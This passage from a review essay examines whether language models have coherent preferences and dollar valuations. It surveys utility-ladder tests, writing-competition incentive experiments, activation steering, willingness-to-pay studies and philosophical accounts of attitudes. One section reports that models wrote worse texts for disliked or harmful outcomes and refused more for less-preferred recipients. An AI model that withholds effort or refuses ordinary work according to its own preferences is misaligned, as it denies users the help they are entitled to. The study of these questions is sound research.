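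The paper's less strict measures show that most sequences rise overall, with small reversals. One measure is how much of the variation in the seven win rates is explained by the closest curve that never reverses. The average was .932, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula to 80 percent of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest from the version's position on the ladder and the alternative it faced. When they compared a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome with one in which it did not, the formula gave that outcome a higher probability of being chosen in the first trial 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent after they shuffled the positions.

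The clearest contrast comes from a GLM-4.5 model that was not trained to follow instructions. Only 10.1 percent of its sequences passed the strict test, but a version's position on the ladder helped predict the model's choices for 99 percent of the ladders. The model responded to the quality of an outcome, but not reliably enough to keep seven neighboring versions in order.

Models did much better when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 picked the better version 99.0 percent of the time, though this is partly because Ajayi and colleagues kept only ladders whose order GPT-5.5 had recognized. The order became unreliable when each version was compared with something of a different kind. In the human experiments, the order of prices was also less stable between categories than within them.

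This also helps reconcile the ladder results with a cycle rate below 1 percent. Random sets of three outcomes mostly involve large differences in value, while neighboring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. A model can get nearly all the large differences right and still confuse many small ones.

Scores also varied by topic. Without reasoning, they averaged 68 percent on ladders about life and species and 38 percent on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less consistent on topics where the people who wrote their training data disagree. But there were only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, another low-scoring topic, so a few unusual ladders could explain the pattern.

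### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Someone who wants an outcome will usually make some effort to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities predict such effort in seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first used the Thurstonian method to fit utilities to outcomes in four domains. Three domains covered numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or nationality, and the fourth covered political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and domain, so the preferences were very coherent by the usual standard.

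The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of the study, a winning essay on bike lanes would save 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models that did not see the outcomes judged which text was better.

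The table shows how often the judges preferred the first text in each comparison, leaving out ties. A rate of 50 percent means no difference.

| First text compared with second | First text won | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Appeal for maximum effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
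| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The null result for preferred outcomes is precise because it rests on 8,400 pairs of prompts. At the upper end of its interval, a preferred outcome would raise the win rate 3.6 points above chance, while a direct appeal for effort raised it by almost 27 points. A preferred outcome reliably helped in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal reliably helped in 25.

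Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Making the preferred outcomes more attractive did not help. Larger gaps in utility did not produce more wins, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the work compared with a competition that had no stated outcome. Letting the models reason, which gave them time to take the outcome into account, made no difference on the essay task. The models also could have done better, since texts written with the appeal for effort easily beat those written with the ordinary prompt, while texts written for a preferred outcome beat them only 48.6 percent of the time.

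The appeal for effort is an imperfect comparison, though, because it is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. The panda prompt also included an instruction to focus solely on the essay topic, which is a reason to ignore the pandas. A model that obeyed both prompts would produce the observed results whether or not it had a preference about pandas.

The harmful outcomes, which included research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, are a better comparison because the prompts presented them in the same way as the preferred ones. After Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the remaining texts written for harmful outcomes were worse than those written for no stated outcome. The models therefore did process what the sponsor would fund, and at least some outcomes affected their work. This also counts against a suggestion by one reader of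 *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that the models simply recognized the competition as fake.

But the same result limits the conclusion. The researchers chose the harmful outcomes because models had probably learned to avoid them in training, not from any model's fitted ranking. Models may hold back for outcomes they rank very low even if they do not try harder for outcomes they rank high. The main experiment offers a hint of this, since the preferred side won more often at the largest gaps in utility. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to poor work for disliked policies.

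The study also has no human comparison group. A professional translator may care a great deal about pandas and still translate equally well for every client. People told to concentrate on the text and paid nothing extra might also have shown a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent rankings are not evidence of motivation elsewhere. Their results support this well for the quality of written work, but they did not test the newest frontier models, and other kinds of behavior give different results.

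### What fitted preferences do predict

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of behavior in the same models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five frontier models, identified only as A to E, from two companies. They measured preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, using all 2,556 pairs, and also had each model rank 36 of the recipients. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of .91 to .92.

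The models' preferences predicted the advice they gave in separate conversations, though nobody had told them to act on those preferences. When a user was deciding between two recipients, the models' advice matched their preferences almost perfectly (correlations of .94 to .98). When the models suggested how to divide 100,000 dollars among 36 recipients, the correlations were .80 to .91. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they preferred less (correlations of .57 to .83).

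When a user asks where to donate, the question is still quite close to a researcher asking which charity the model prefers, so a model that names the same charity both times has answered two similar questions consistently. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative, because the model is no longer choosing between the two recipients.

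When Slama and colleagues attached the recipients to other tasks, the link mostly disappeared. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, and correct answers would help a user win money for a given recipient. Models B and C were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. Model D showed the opposite pattern, and Models A and E showed no clear relationship. On the same task, Model C refused more often for recipients it preferred less, while Model D refused more often for those it preferred more.

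No model showed a significant effect on harder tasks that required tools, including web research and computer security challenges. These tests used only ten recipients, with five runs of each task per recipient, so they could easily have missed a small effect. The reading task had far more data, and the differences were tiny. These results and those of the writing competition suggest that a model's preference for an outcome has little influence on how well it does an unrelated task.

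A preference for the task itself may be different. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, one task per session. In other sessions they chose between two tasks and had to do the one they picked. They made each choice twice. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other, but the ratings did not differ significantly when its choice changed.

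When a reader raised this study, Ackerman replied that a model's rating of its motivation may partly be a forecast of how well it will do the task. In the writing competition, the task stayed the same and only the outcome changed, so such a forecast could not produce an effect. The two findings are therefore compatible, because a model's ratings can predict which task it takes on without showing that a desirable result would make it work harder.

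These results are all correlations, so a model's stated preference and its behavior could both come from something else in its training. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing a model's internal activity. The researchers trained simple formulas to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. This gave them a direction in each model's activity that tracked its preferences, even when a prompt changed them. In Gemma, they added this direction while the model read one task and subtracted it while the model read the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

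Gemma's choices between tasks therefore depend on something internal that resembles a preference, not only on the letters or wording of the options. But the experiment measured only which task the model picks, so it does not show whether the same direction would affect the quality of its work.

Even a preference inferred from choices in one setting may not apply in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from one-off questions and then from strategic games. The models appeared more concerned about both in the questions than in the games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questions and a much lower one in the games. The casino players in Slovic's study were similarly inconsistent when they chose between bets and then priced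 them.

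## Dollar valuations given by language models

Dollar amounts, unlike fitted utilities, have a fixed zero and unit, so researchers can compare a model's dollar valuations with what people would pay. But most studies ask a model to predict what somebody else would pay or to choose on that person's behalf, and a model could do either well without valuing anything itself.

### Two ways to ask about the same difference

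Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms on July 27 and 28, 2026. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt included a short description of a user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low. For some questions, the models were given one item without a price and had to estimate the most the user would pay for it. For others, they were given two items with prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two. A positive answer means the second offer is better and could cost more. Each model answered every question 15 times, each time in a fresh context.

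Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the item's value to the user minus its price. If all the answers come from one set of values, the average answers should pass two checks.

The path check uses only comparisons between offers. Suppose that, in a model's comparisons, raising the price of flight B by 20 dollars makes it only as good as flight A, and raising the price of flight C by 30 dollars makes it only as good as B. When the model compares A and C directly, raising C's price by 50 dollars should make it only as good as A.

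The value check compares the two types of question. If the model states values *v*(*x*) and *v*(*y*) for two items with prices *p* and *q*, its direct answer about the second offer should equal

[*v*(*y*) − *q*] − [*v*(*x*) − *p*]

In an invented example, room A costs 200 dollars and room B costs 260. The model gives 240 dollars as the most the user would pay for A and 330 as the most for B. Room A is worth 40 dollars more than its price and room B 70 dollars more, so B's price could rise by 30 dollars before the two rooms were equally good deals. Suppose the model also gives 30 dollars when it compares the rooms directly. The table shows what happens if something changes the stated values but not the direct answer.

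| Change to the stated values | Room A | Room B | Price change they imply | Direct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 330 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Add 100 dollars | 340 | 430 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Subtract 100 dollars | 140 | 230 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 360 | 495 | 75 | 30 | 45 |

Adding 100 dollars to both values doesn't change the difference between them, so the value check still holds. It also holds after subtracting 100 dollars from both, although the user should then book neither room. The path check doesn't use the stated values. The audit therefore cannot detect an additive shift in the values, however large.

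Multiplying the values by 1.5 makes the value check fail because the difference between the two rooms' values rises from 90 dollars to 135, while their prices and the direct answer of 30 stay the same. If the model valued both rooms 1.5 times as highly in every question, its direct answer would rise to 75 and the check would hold again. A failure therefore shows that the two types of question disagree by more than a constant amount, but not that the level of the values is arbitrary. The anchored prices for keyboards and dinners looked closer to a multiplicative shift than an additive one. The audit would catch such a shift only if it affected stated values and direct comparisons differently.

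### What the audit found

Ford and colleagues also gave each item the value that best fitted all of a model's answers, then measured the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price. The table shows this error, followed by the share of comparisons that failed each check. A comparison failed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap excluded zero, which would happen about 5 percent of the time even if the true gap were zero.

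| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Failed path check | Failed value check | Reversed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
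| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen failed the checks least often but had the largest error for hotels. Its answers presumably varied more between calls, which widens the confidence intervals and makes a real gap harder to detect. The failure rates are therefore a poor way to rank the models by consistency.

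The large errors for hotels are partly due to the design. There were only three rooms, which differed in their star rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5), at prices of 100, 550 and 1,000 dollars. The fit used three values to explain 23 average answers for hotels, compared with 19 values to explain 38 answers for flights. Some of the offers were also strange, such as a half-star room for 1,000 dollars.

A difference in scale between the two types of question cannot explain all the failures. If a model's direct answers were all 1.5 times too large, it would fail the value check but pass the path check, because the direct comparison and the sum of the steps would grow by the same factor. Every model except Qwen failed the path check far more often than expected by chance, so those models' direct comparisons were also inconsistent with one another.

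The gap widened when Ford and colleagues split four comparisons into more steps. Going from two steps to 16 raised the average gap from 5.8 to 11.6 percent of the price for GPT-5.5, and from 8.3 to 36.2 percent for GPT-OSS 120B. A constant dollar bias towards the second offer would make the gap 15 times as large with 16 steps as with two. In five of the six models the gap grew only two- to fivefold, so such a bias is unlikely to be the main cause.

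The last column of the table counts the comparisons in which the stated values clearly favored one offer and the direct answer clearly favored the other. All models together produced 19 such reversals in 288 comparisons, with 12 for flights, six for apartments and one for hotels. The hotel answers had the largest dollar errors but almost always kept the offers in the same order, probably because the offers were so far apart. Much smaller errors were enough to change which flight an agent would book.

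People also contradict themselves between choosing and pricing, as the casino players did with their bets. But a mismatch between a group's choices and its prices is weak evidence of unstable preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, 2026) reanalysed 323 experiments on risky choices. After allowing for noise and differences between people, they found that only 20 percent were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. When they had choices and valuations from the same people and made stronger assumptions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of the groups they tested.

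Noise is a less convincing explanation for the models' reversals, because each reversal comes from a single model and counted only if both averages differed clearly from zero. But Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their audit can't show whether the models are less consistent than the users they describe.

### Willingness to pay inferred from hotel choices

Researchers can also infer willingness to pay without asking for a dollar amount. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between two hotel rooms for a user. The 240 pairs of rooms varied in price and six other features. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the log-odds of choosing a room. For example, if club access raises the log-odds by 1.2 and every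 extra 100 Hong Kong dollars lowers them by 0.3, the estimated willingness to pay for access is 400 Hong Kong dollars.

Including price among the features puts the utilities in dollars, but like other utilities fitted to forced choices, they have no absolute level. The method can therefore measure how much an improvement to the room is worth, but not the room's total value.

The table shows the average valuations in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt gave no information about the user. The averages combine both room orders. The experiment was modelled on a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues, and the human figures come from that study.

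| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

The models mostly gave higher valuations than people did, and they also ranked the items differently. People valued the view most and the refundable booking least. All three models valued club access most and the refundable booking second, and they valued the view at less than half the human figure. No single multiplier could turn the human valuations into any of the models', because some would have to rise and others fall.

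Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did not produce usable estimates. Some kept picking the first room whatever its features, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

### How far prompts move the valuations

Information about the user greatly changed the models' valuations. Three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Gemini always chose the cheaper room when the prompt described a student on a tight budget. Its value for club access rose from 849 to 92,562 Hong Kong dollars when the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything.

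The last figure, 92,562 dollars, is a poor estimate of what anyone would pay for breakfast and cocktails, but the model's answers may still reflect the traveller's preferences quite well. A traveller who doesn't pay has little reason to care about the price. The calculation divides by the weight that price has in the model's answers, so the inferred WTP grows without limit as that weight approaches zero.

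These prompts contain relevant information, unlike a social security number. Changes in wording are a better test of irrelevant influences, though some also change the content. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of club access, its valuation roughly halved, but the shorter version also left out that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails. Paraphrases that kept the content changed Gemini's valuations only a little but Llama's a great deal, in some cases to below zero. Converting the prices to US dollars, which made the numbers about eight times smaller, had a modest effect overall.

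The language of the prompt can have a much larger effect. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examined how much money six models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Mixtral, would accept for an inconvenience such as waiting. Switching from English to another language almost always raised the amount, sometimes as much as 100-fold. Mixtral and Llama accepted between 1 and 10 euros in English, but Mixtral in Dutch and Chinese, and Llama in Chinese, rejected anything below 1,000 euros. Differences in the cost of living did not clearly explain the pattern.

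The form of the question also affects how high a model's valuation is. Alexander and Kling had models advise a household on a tax for cleaner rivers and lakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for the tax every time at 3,000 dollars a year, the highest amount they tested. But when they asked it for the most the household should pay, its median answers were between 575 and 1,650 dollars, even though that household had a higher income. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

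### High levels with a familiar pattern

The two newest models in that study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were much more orderly in September 2026. They supported the tax less often as it rose, and they valued larger improvements more. Because the models could vote no, the study could also measure how high their valuations were, which is not possible with a forced choice between two rooms. For a household with a $75,000 income, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times.

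The models' relative valuations were closer to people's than their dollar amounts were. People and both models valued the same two of the survey's nine improvements most highly. The models gave higher values than people did, but by varying multiples. Sonnet 5's valuations were 2.8 to 5.6 times the human means, and Terra's were 3.6 to 8.4 times. The models' valuations also rose faster with household income than people's usually do.

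This resembles coherent arbitrariness in that orderly answers did not guarantee a sensible level. But it does not show that anything irrelevant set the level. The models may have been generous with the household's money, or have used a rule such as a fixed share of income, as Alexander and Kling suggest.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found a closer match in size between people and a model. The researchers showed pairs of fictional life stories to 2,907 Americans and to GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American. The 28 basic stories differed in things like family, career and hobbies, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They had not yet published the human results, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them in training.

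Because income varied, the researchers could express the value of each story as a difference in income. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its valuations explained 84 percent of the variation in the human ones. The slope between them was 1.00, so a story worth 10 percent more income to people was worth about the same to the model. The confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, so a match this close is partly luck.

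The match was looser for individual features. GPT-5.4 valued a longer life 44 percent more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32 percent less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include large differences. When the model reasoned first, its implied prices moved further from people's. It valued a longer life 126 percent more than they did and avoiding hardship 75 percent more. Yet reasoning also made it slightly better at predicting which story a person would choose.

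### Predicting a particular person

GPT-5.4's choices correlated more strongly with a person's choice (.33) than another person's choice did (.22). Its answers were less noisy than human ones and usually followed the majority, so the higher correlation does not show that the model captured individual preferences.

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested this by telling the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version also their attitudes to money, risk and a long life. These details changed the model's choices considerably but hardly made them better predictions. With all the details, the correlation with the respondents' choices rose from .33 to .36 when the model answered directly and fell from .36 to .33 when it reasoned first. So when a model changes its choices in response to a description of a user, that is not good evidence that it has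 estimated the user's preferences correctly. This matters for the hotel experiment, where nobody could check the choices made for the travellers because they were fictional.

### Prices with no user in the prompt

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) came closer to measuring a model's own valuations by leaving the user out. Kireyev told 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several Gemma and Llama models, that they were each booking a room in New York for one night. Five models mostly took whichever room came first. For 20 of the others, Kireyev could estimate how much more they would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, at a typical price of $250. The estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Earlier studies of hotel prices and bookings suggest that people would pay between nothing and about $61, although those studies used different methods.

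The dollar amounts again depended on the prompt. The value Phi-4 Mini placed on a review point fell from 1,020 to 147 dollars when it reasoned before choosing. Gemma2 9B's rose from 70 to 215 dollars when the prompt asked it to book for a value-conscious client. Across six models, the ranking of the models by this measure was more stable than the amounts, but this does not show that any one model kept its valuations of different goods in the same order.

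Even without a user, a model's choices may reflect a standing tendency to trade price against quality in a certain way, or the model may be imitating a typical hotel guest. The model doesn't pay for the room or sleep in it, so the usual reason a person's price reflects what she wants doesn't apply.

People typically demand more to give up an item than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), small models including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B did the opposite, giving lower prices for selling an item than for buying it. An agent that acted on both prices could repeatedly buy a mug for 10 dollars and sell it for 8. But the prompts asked for the "MINIMUM" selling price and the "MAXIMUM" buying price, and those words alone may have lowered the first price and raised the second.

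## Whether orderly structure is enough to attribute an attitude

A student might offer 16 dollars for a keyboard after seeing one random number and 56 after seeing another, but offer less for a trackball both times. She may value the keyboard at a particular sum, which the number changes. She may prefer the keyboard to the trackball without having any view of what either is worth in dollars. Or she may have no preference and simply know how to put prices in a sensible order. The same three explanations would be possible for a language model that gave the same answers. More prices alone would not show which is right, because that also depends on what it takes to have a preference.

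### Choice, interpretation and inner states

Economists who hold a revealed-preference view need only consistent choice to attribute a preference. Ariely and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's point that ordinal utility, which records only the order of a person's options, assumes nothing about her psychology except that she behaves consistently. By this standard, a student with high digits who would pay 50 dollars for the keyboard prefers it to the money, and a student with low digits who would refuse prefers the money. It does not matter that the digits helped cause these preferences. Becker's random buyers do not meet the standard, because only their average behavior is orderly.

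The view is less helpful if the same student would reverse her choice after seeing a new number. Its defenders can count the reversal as a change of preference, or treat a keyboard offered after a high number as a different option from one offered after a low number. Either way, her choices stay consistent, but she may prefer the keyboard to 50 dollars only while she is answering the question.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them is a good explanation of its behavior as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, trace the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a more specific version from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in which the hypothesis must also treat the system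 as rational and predict its actions well enough.

Lederman and Mahowald turned to this view because language models can apparently use a new name to refer to something, which is puzzling if models only pass on the meaning of human text. An intention to refer would explain this ability. They stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures could have attitudes, and that having them does not require consciousness or intelligence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats knowledge, beliefs and desires as less demanding to attribute to language models than conscious experience.

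An interpretationist would compare hypotheses about the student's attitudes. "She values the keyboard at 56 dollars" fits the price she wrote down but would be a poor guide to her answer if she were asked again after a different number. "She prefers the keyboard to the trackball and has no firm dollar value for either" fits more of her behavior. Other behavior also counts, such as the choices between noise and vise, which the anchor did not detectably change. Interpretationism therefore tends to attribute part of the attitude to her, namely the preference without a firm dollar value.

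A common worry is that the interpretationist standard is too easy to meet. David Chalmers uses the terms quasi-belief and quasi-desire for states that meet it, and leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, would then have quasi-desires. An interpretationist can answer that a short list of rules predicts ELIZA's replies better than attributing any desire to it does.

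Realists about mental states hold that orderly valuations reflect an attitude only if the right kind of inner state produces them. Two students could write down identical prices, one because she imagined using the keyboard and the other because she copied her neighbor's prices. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. They survey theories of what makes an inner state represent something: carrying information about it, being caused by it, having relations to other states that mirror relations in the world, or having the function of indicating it. They argue that language models meet key conditions from these theories, but they do not think the data settle whether models have minds.

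According to the mirroring theory, inner states represent things partly because of the order among them. A model's orderly answers are only indirect evidence that its inner states have this order.

Order is also only one thing a realist would check. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024. The internal state should track the truth (accuracy), fit with related states (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity) and influence what the model does (use). If we adapt these to valuations, accuracy mostly doesn't apply, because the price a person is willing to pay has no correct answer. Orderly structure is a form of coherence, so a realist would still have to check uniformity and use.

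It is doubtful that either people or models value things uniformly, because their orderings are less stable across categories than within them. The evidence that models' orderings guide what they do is mixed. Changing Gemma's internal activity changed which task it chose, but models in the writing competition did not produce better work for an outcome they preferred.

Ariely and colleagues accept that ordinal utility may correctly represent people's choices in narrow circumstances, but deny that it then reveals preferences "in any nonvacuous sense", because memory can make choices consistent. Someone who remembers all her earlier choices, and accepts that preferring *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* means preferring *x* to *z*, will never violate that rule, however arbitrary her first choice was.

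They also expect people to respond to the changes they notice but to miss many others. They quote the economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that a sudden tax on a particular wine might stop people from drinking it, while a small tax that grew slowly would not startle them into giving it up. They also cite a survey of employers in which morale suffered when workers' pay fell below what they used to earn, but hardly depended on pay at other firms. Someone with a settled value for a wine or an hour of work should care about the total price or wage, whether or not it has just changed.

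This argument casts more doubt on the level of the students' prices than on their order, because memory of earlier answers cannot explain how students knew which wine was better. It is weaker still when applied to a language model that keeps its prices in order across fresh contexts, where it has no earlier answers to remember.

An irrelevant cause can produce a real preference. Someone may love a city because a cancelled flight once left her there for a week, and her love is real if it shapes what she does afterwards. Similarly, a high number could in principle give a student a real and lasting taste for keyboards. This answers Ariely and colleagues, who ask how a price that depends so strongly on a social security number could reveal a true preference. A better objection is that another number might easily change the price again. Yoon and Fong found that about half the effect survived for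 weeks, which suggests that some of these prices did last, although a lasting price does not necessarily reflect a lasting desire.

### What a utility function establishes

The strongest mathematical support for inferring preferences from choices comes from representation theorems. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe their typical form in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, including transitivity, then there is a probability function and a utility function that together rank her options by expected utility exactly as she ranks them. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

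Some philosophers identify these two functions with the person's actual degrees of belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this does not make it a teller. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain action would do so, yet he is still disposed to keep her safe. Since his preferences are the same, the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

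Meacham and Weisberg anticipate the objection that such a Holmes is impossible, because part of wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. They answer that this objection depends on an additional claim about how desire and action are connected, which does not follow from the theorem. Interpretationists accept a claim of that kind, but they have to argue for it separately.

Even when a theory fits someone's preferences perfectly, more than one psychology could explain them. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott discusses Lyle Zynda's (2000) result that whenever someone's preferences maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities, the same preferences also maximize a different quantity for degrees of belief that are not probabilities.

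Suppose a woman will pay up to 10 dollars for a ticket that pays 20 dollars if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays 20 dollars if it doesn't. On the usual description, she believes in rain to degree 0.5 and multiplies the prize by 0.5. We could also say that she believes in rain to degree 0.25 and multiplies the prize by the square root of 0.25, which is also 0.5. Her degrees of belief in rain and no rain would then add up to only 0.5, so they would not be probabilities, but both descriptions predict the same prices.

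Elliott asks whether such alternatives describe different minds or are only different notations, like Fahrenheit and centigrade. Zynda's result is harmless if they are only notations, but if they describe different minds, we cannot tell from the person's choices which one the person has.

Fitted utilities for language models raise the same issue. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a parrot 80 percent of the time. We can give the kayak a weight of 4 and the parrot a weight of 1, and predict the choice from the kayak's share of the total, 4 out of 5. Or we can take the logarithms of these weights, 1.39 and 0, and predict the choice from their difference with a logistic curve. The first description makes a ratio look fundamental, and the second makes a difference look fundamental. Both predict the same probabilities for any choice between two outcomes, so such choices can't favor either description.

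A defender can also define utility broadly enough to cover almost any behavior. In an earlier draft, *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg note that many people will drive across town to pay 40 dollars instead of 50 for groceries, but not to pay 2,285 instead of 2,295 for a computer, though the saving is the same. The defender could say that these shoppers get special satisfaction from cheap groceries. But if utility includes every impulse and habit that affects a choice, Meacham and Weisberg argue, it becomes merely "the residue of preference" after we factor out belief. The defender could likewise say that high digits made students like the keyboards more, and no price that a student wrote down could count against that explanation.

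### Cheap fits and new cases

Ajayi and colleagues cite Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014) for the more general claim that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Isaacs's paper belongs to a debate about whether moral theories based on duties can use expected utility. It makes a proposal that, according to *Duty And Doubt*, Isaacs does not endorse, but the claim about fitting does not depend on that proposal.

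Taken literally, the claim is true only if we accept a poor fit or divide the options very finely. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of choice. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of them match a ranking without ties, so random choices would fit such a ranking about once in 10 million attempts.

Suppose a model's choices form a cycle: it prefers a kayak to a parrot, the parrot to a horse and the horse to the kayak. We can still fit a ranking by treating a kayak offered against a parrot as a different outcome from a kayak offered against a horse. This is easy, since it works for any choices, but it is useless for prediction because each new pair contains two outcomes that have no utility yet.

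Predicting new choices is therefore a good reply to the objection that utilities are easy to fit. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to some of a model's choices predicted others, and on the ladders an outcome's position helped predict held-out choices. Ajayi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current models show a regularity inherited from their training data rather than coherent valuation. They would take near-perfect ordering across all topics as much stronger evidence of coherent values.

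People also pick up many of their values from what others say and write, which makes the contrast between inheriting a regularity and having a value less clear-cut. Ajayi and colleagues did not test people on the ladders, so it is unclear whether people would meet the standard of near-perfect ordering.

Predictable responses aren't enough to establish a preference either. A balance scale tips towards the heavier of two objects. Its responses never form a cycle, and the objects' weights predict its response to any new pair. Hardly anyone would say that the scale prefers heavy objects, since saying so adds nothing to what we know from the weights.

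A preference should explain more than choices between pairs of options. Someone who wants a kayak will usually choose something else if she learns that it leaks. She may also save up for a kayak, look for one or recommend one to a friend. The same desire, combined with her beliefs, explains all these actions, and no single rule like "pick the heavier one" could do the same. Language models so far show part of this range of behavior. Their fitted preferences predict the advice they give much better than they predict how well the models do unrelated work.

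A desire can explain actions only in combination with beliefs, so it also matters whether we can measure what a model believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether models' beliefs predict their actions in decision problems. In these tests, the probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. With such measures, researchers could change what a model believes about an outcome and check whether its choices change as the fitted utilities predict.

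### A vague valuation or none at all

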